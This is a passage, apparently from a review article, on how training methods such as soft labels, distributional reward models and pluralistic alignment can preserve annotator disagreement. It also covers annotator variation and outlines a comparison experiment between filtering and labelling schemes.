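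Different lists of beliefs can predict the same answers, so a good prediction doesn't show that the beliefs are real. Li and colleagues therefore built an artificial test in which each simulated person followed one of four known rules. The model sorted their answers into the right groups almost perfectly. On a real painting, however, it gave a 37% share to a belief whose holders would mostly feel sad, when no annotator had chosen sadness. The training also scores only the predictions that follow from the beliefs, not the written descriptions of them.

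### Reward models with more than one peak

Preference training can also preserve more information about disagreement. If half the raters give an answer 5 points and half give it 1, an ordinary reward model learns a score of about 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describe reward models that predict a distribution of scores instead, so they can represent both groups. The diffusion model predicted distributions with several peaks more often when raters disagreed strongly. Fang and colleagues use a simpler version that predicts an average and a spread.

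A language model won't learn to convey disagreement among raters if the developer trains it to maximize the average reward. An answer that 60% of people rate 5 and 40% rate 1 averages 3.4, so it scores higher than an answer that everyone rates 3. The language model learns to give the divisive answer, just as it would if everyone had rated it 3.4.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) proposes training on the distribution of opinions within a group, so that DPO doesn't favor the majority. Li and colleagues tested this method on US surveys and found that it did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on people's answers.

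### What does a user see?

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most direct way to put disagreement into written answers, which is to train a single model, even a small one, to include several defensible perspectives in one response. Li and colleagues point out that this method doesn't convey how common each view is.

| Method | Data needed | What one answer can show |
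|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on votes | Several votes per item | A label with a probability |
| Corrected predictions | Survey results for a few questions | The share of people choosing each option |
| Spectrum Tuning | Many people's individual answers | One position, which varies between users |
| Reward for accurate confidence | An answer key or people's votes | An answer with a percentage |
| Belief groups | Votes, with facts about the annotators | Several views with their shares |
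| Reward for covering perspectives | Written perspectives | Several views without shares |

For a user with a contested question, the most useful answer would combine the last two rows. So far, methods that give accurate shares have mostly worked with fixed answer options. Li and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work because, without fixed options, they have no direct way to score a belief's predictions. A developer could have a model predict the shares and then write an answer that includes them, but would still need to check that the answer reports them faithfully.

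### Whose votes count?

All these methods depend on who answered. In their first study, Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches of tweets, although the guidelines were the same. They attribute this mainly to which annotators worked on each batch. Their follow-up found that when the other four annotators agreed, one annotator dissented 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%. Replacing one person on such a small team could noticeably change what a model learns about how divided people are. A survey of a random sample from a defined population avoids much of this problem, but it costs more.

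A vote share also leaves out people's reasons. Two annotators found a hidden argument in the same angry tweet about children's vaccines. A soft label counts their votes as identical, even though one thought the argument was about false data and the other thought it was about political control.

Careless votes are another problem, because a model trained on vote shares learns to treat them as uncertainty. Most of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators found more than two hours of work a day excruciating and reported that the quality of their work fell after that. Collecting more votes from tired annotators makes the shares more precise but doesn't remove the mistakes.

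Removing careless annotators has its own risks. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that spam filters can distort the distribution of labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate noise from systematic disagreement between groups. It outperformed traditional aggregation on synthetic data, but it could treat someone who sincerely disagrees with their own group as noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving less weight to annotators who answer the same question inconsistently, but this would also give less weight to people who are sincerely undecided.

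### A comparison that a team could run

A team with several votes per item could measure how much filtering and voting matter for its own task. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh came close to this on CIFAR-10H by comparing majority, sampled and soft labels, but they didn't include a filtered set.

1. Set aside at least a thousand test items before any filtering, and collect about 50 new votes on each from people who didn't label the training data.
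2. Apply a unanimity filter to the remaining items. If 10,000 items have five votes each and people agree as often as they did on SNLI, about 5,800 will survive.
3. Draw 5,800 items at random from the same 10,000. Make three training sets from them, with majority, sampled and soft labels.
4. Train the same language model on each of the four sets, several times with different random seeds.

| Difference in results | What it measures |
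|---|---|
| Filtered set compared with majority labels | The effect of removing disputed examples |
| Majority compared with sampled labels | The effect of voting |
| Sampled compared with soft labels | The effect of showing votes one at a time |

If the filter removes more items on some topics than others, the random sample should match the filtered set's mix of topics. The team should also change the sampled labels on every pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did this by shuffling each image's votes and using every vote once before repeating any, which worked about as well as drawing votes at random.

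A fifth training set would show whether soft labels teach the model which items people dispute or just make it less confident. The team could shuffle the soft labels among items with the same majority label. This would keep the average disagreement the same but break its link to particular items. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled votes among all their images, and accuracy fell to 12% because most images then had the wrong label.

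For each model, the team would report KL divergence from the votes, ECE against sampled labels and accuracy against majority labels, separately for clear and disputed items. It could then ask each model about the disputed items in ordinary language. Readers who hadn't seen the votes would estimate from each answer how many people in 100 hold each view, and the team would compare their estimates with the actual vote shares. Repeating both tests after preference training would show whether the differences between models last.

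Using sets of equal size also understates the cost of filtering, because the team paid for votes on the 4,200 items it threw away. A second round could train the other three models on all 10,000 items, which would require no more votes than the filtered set did.
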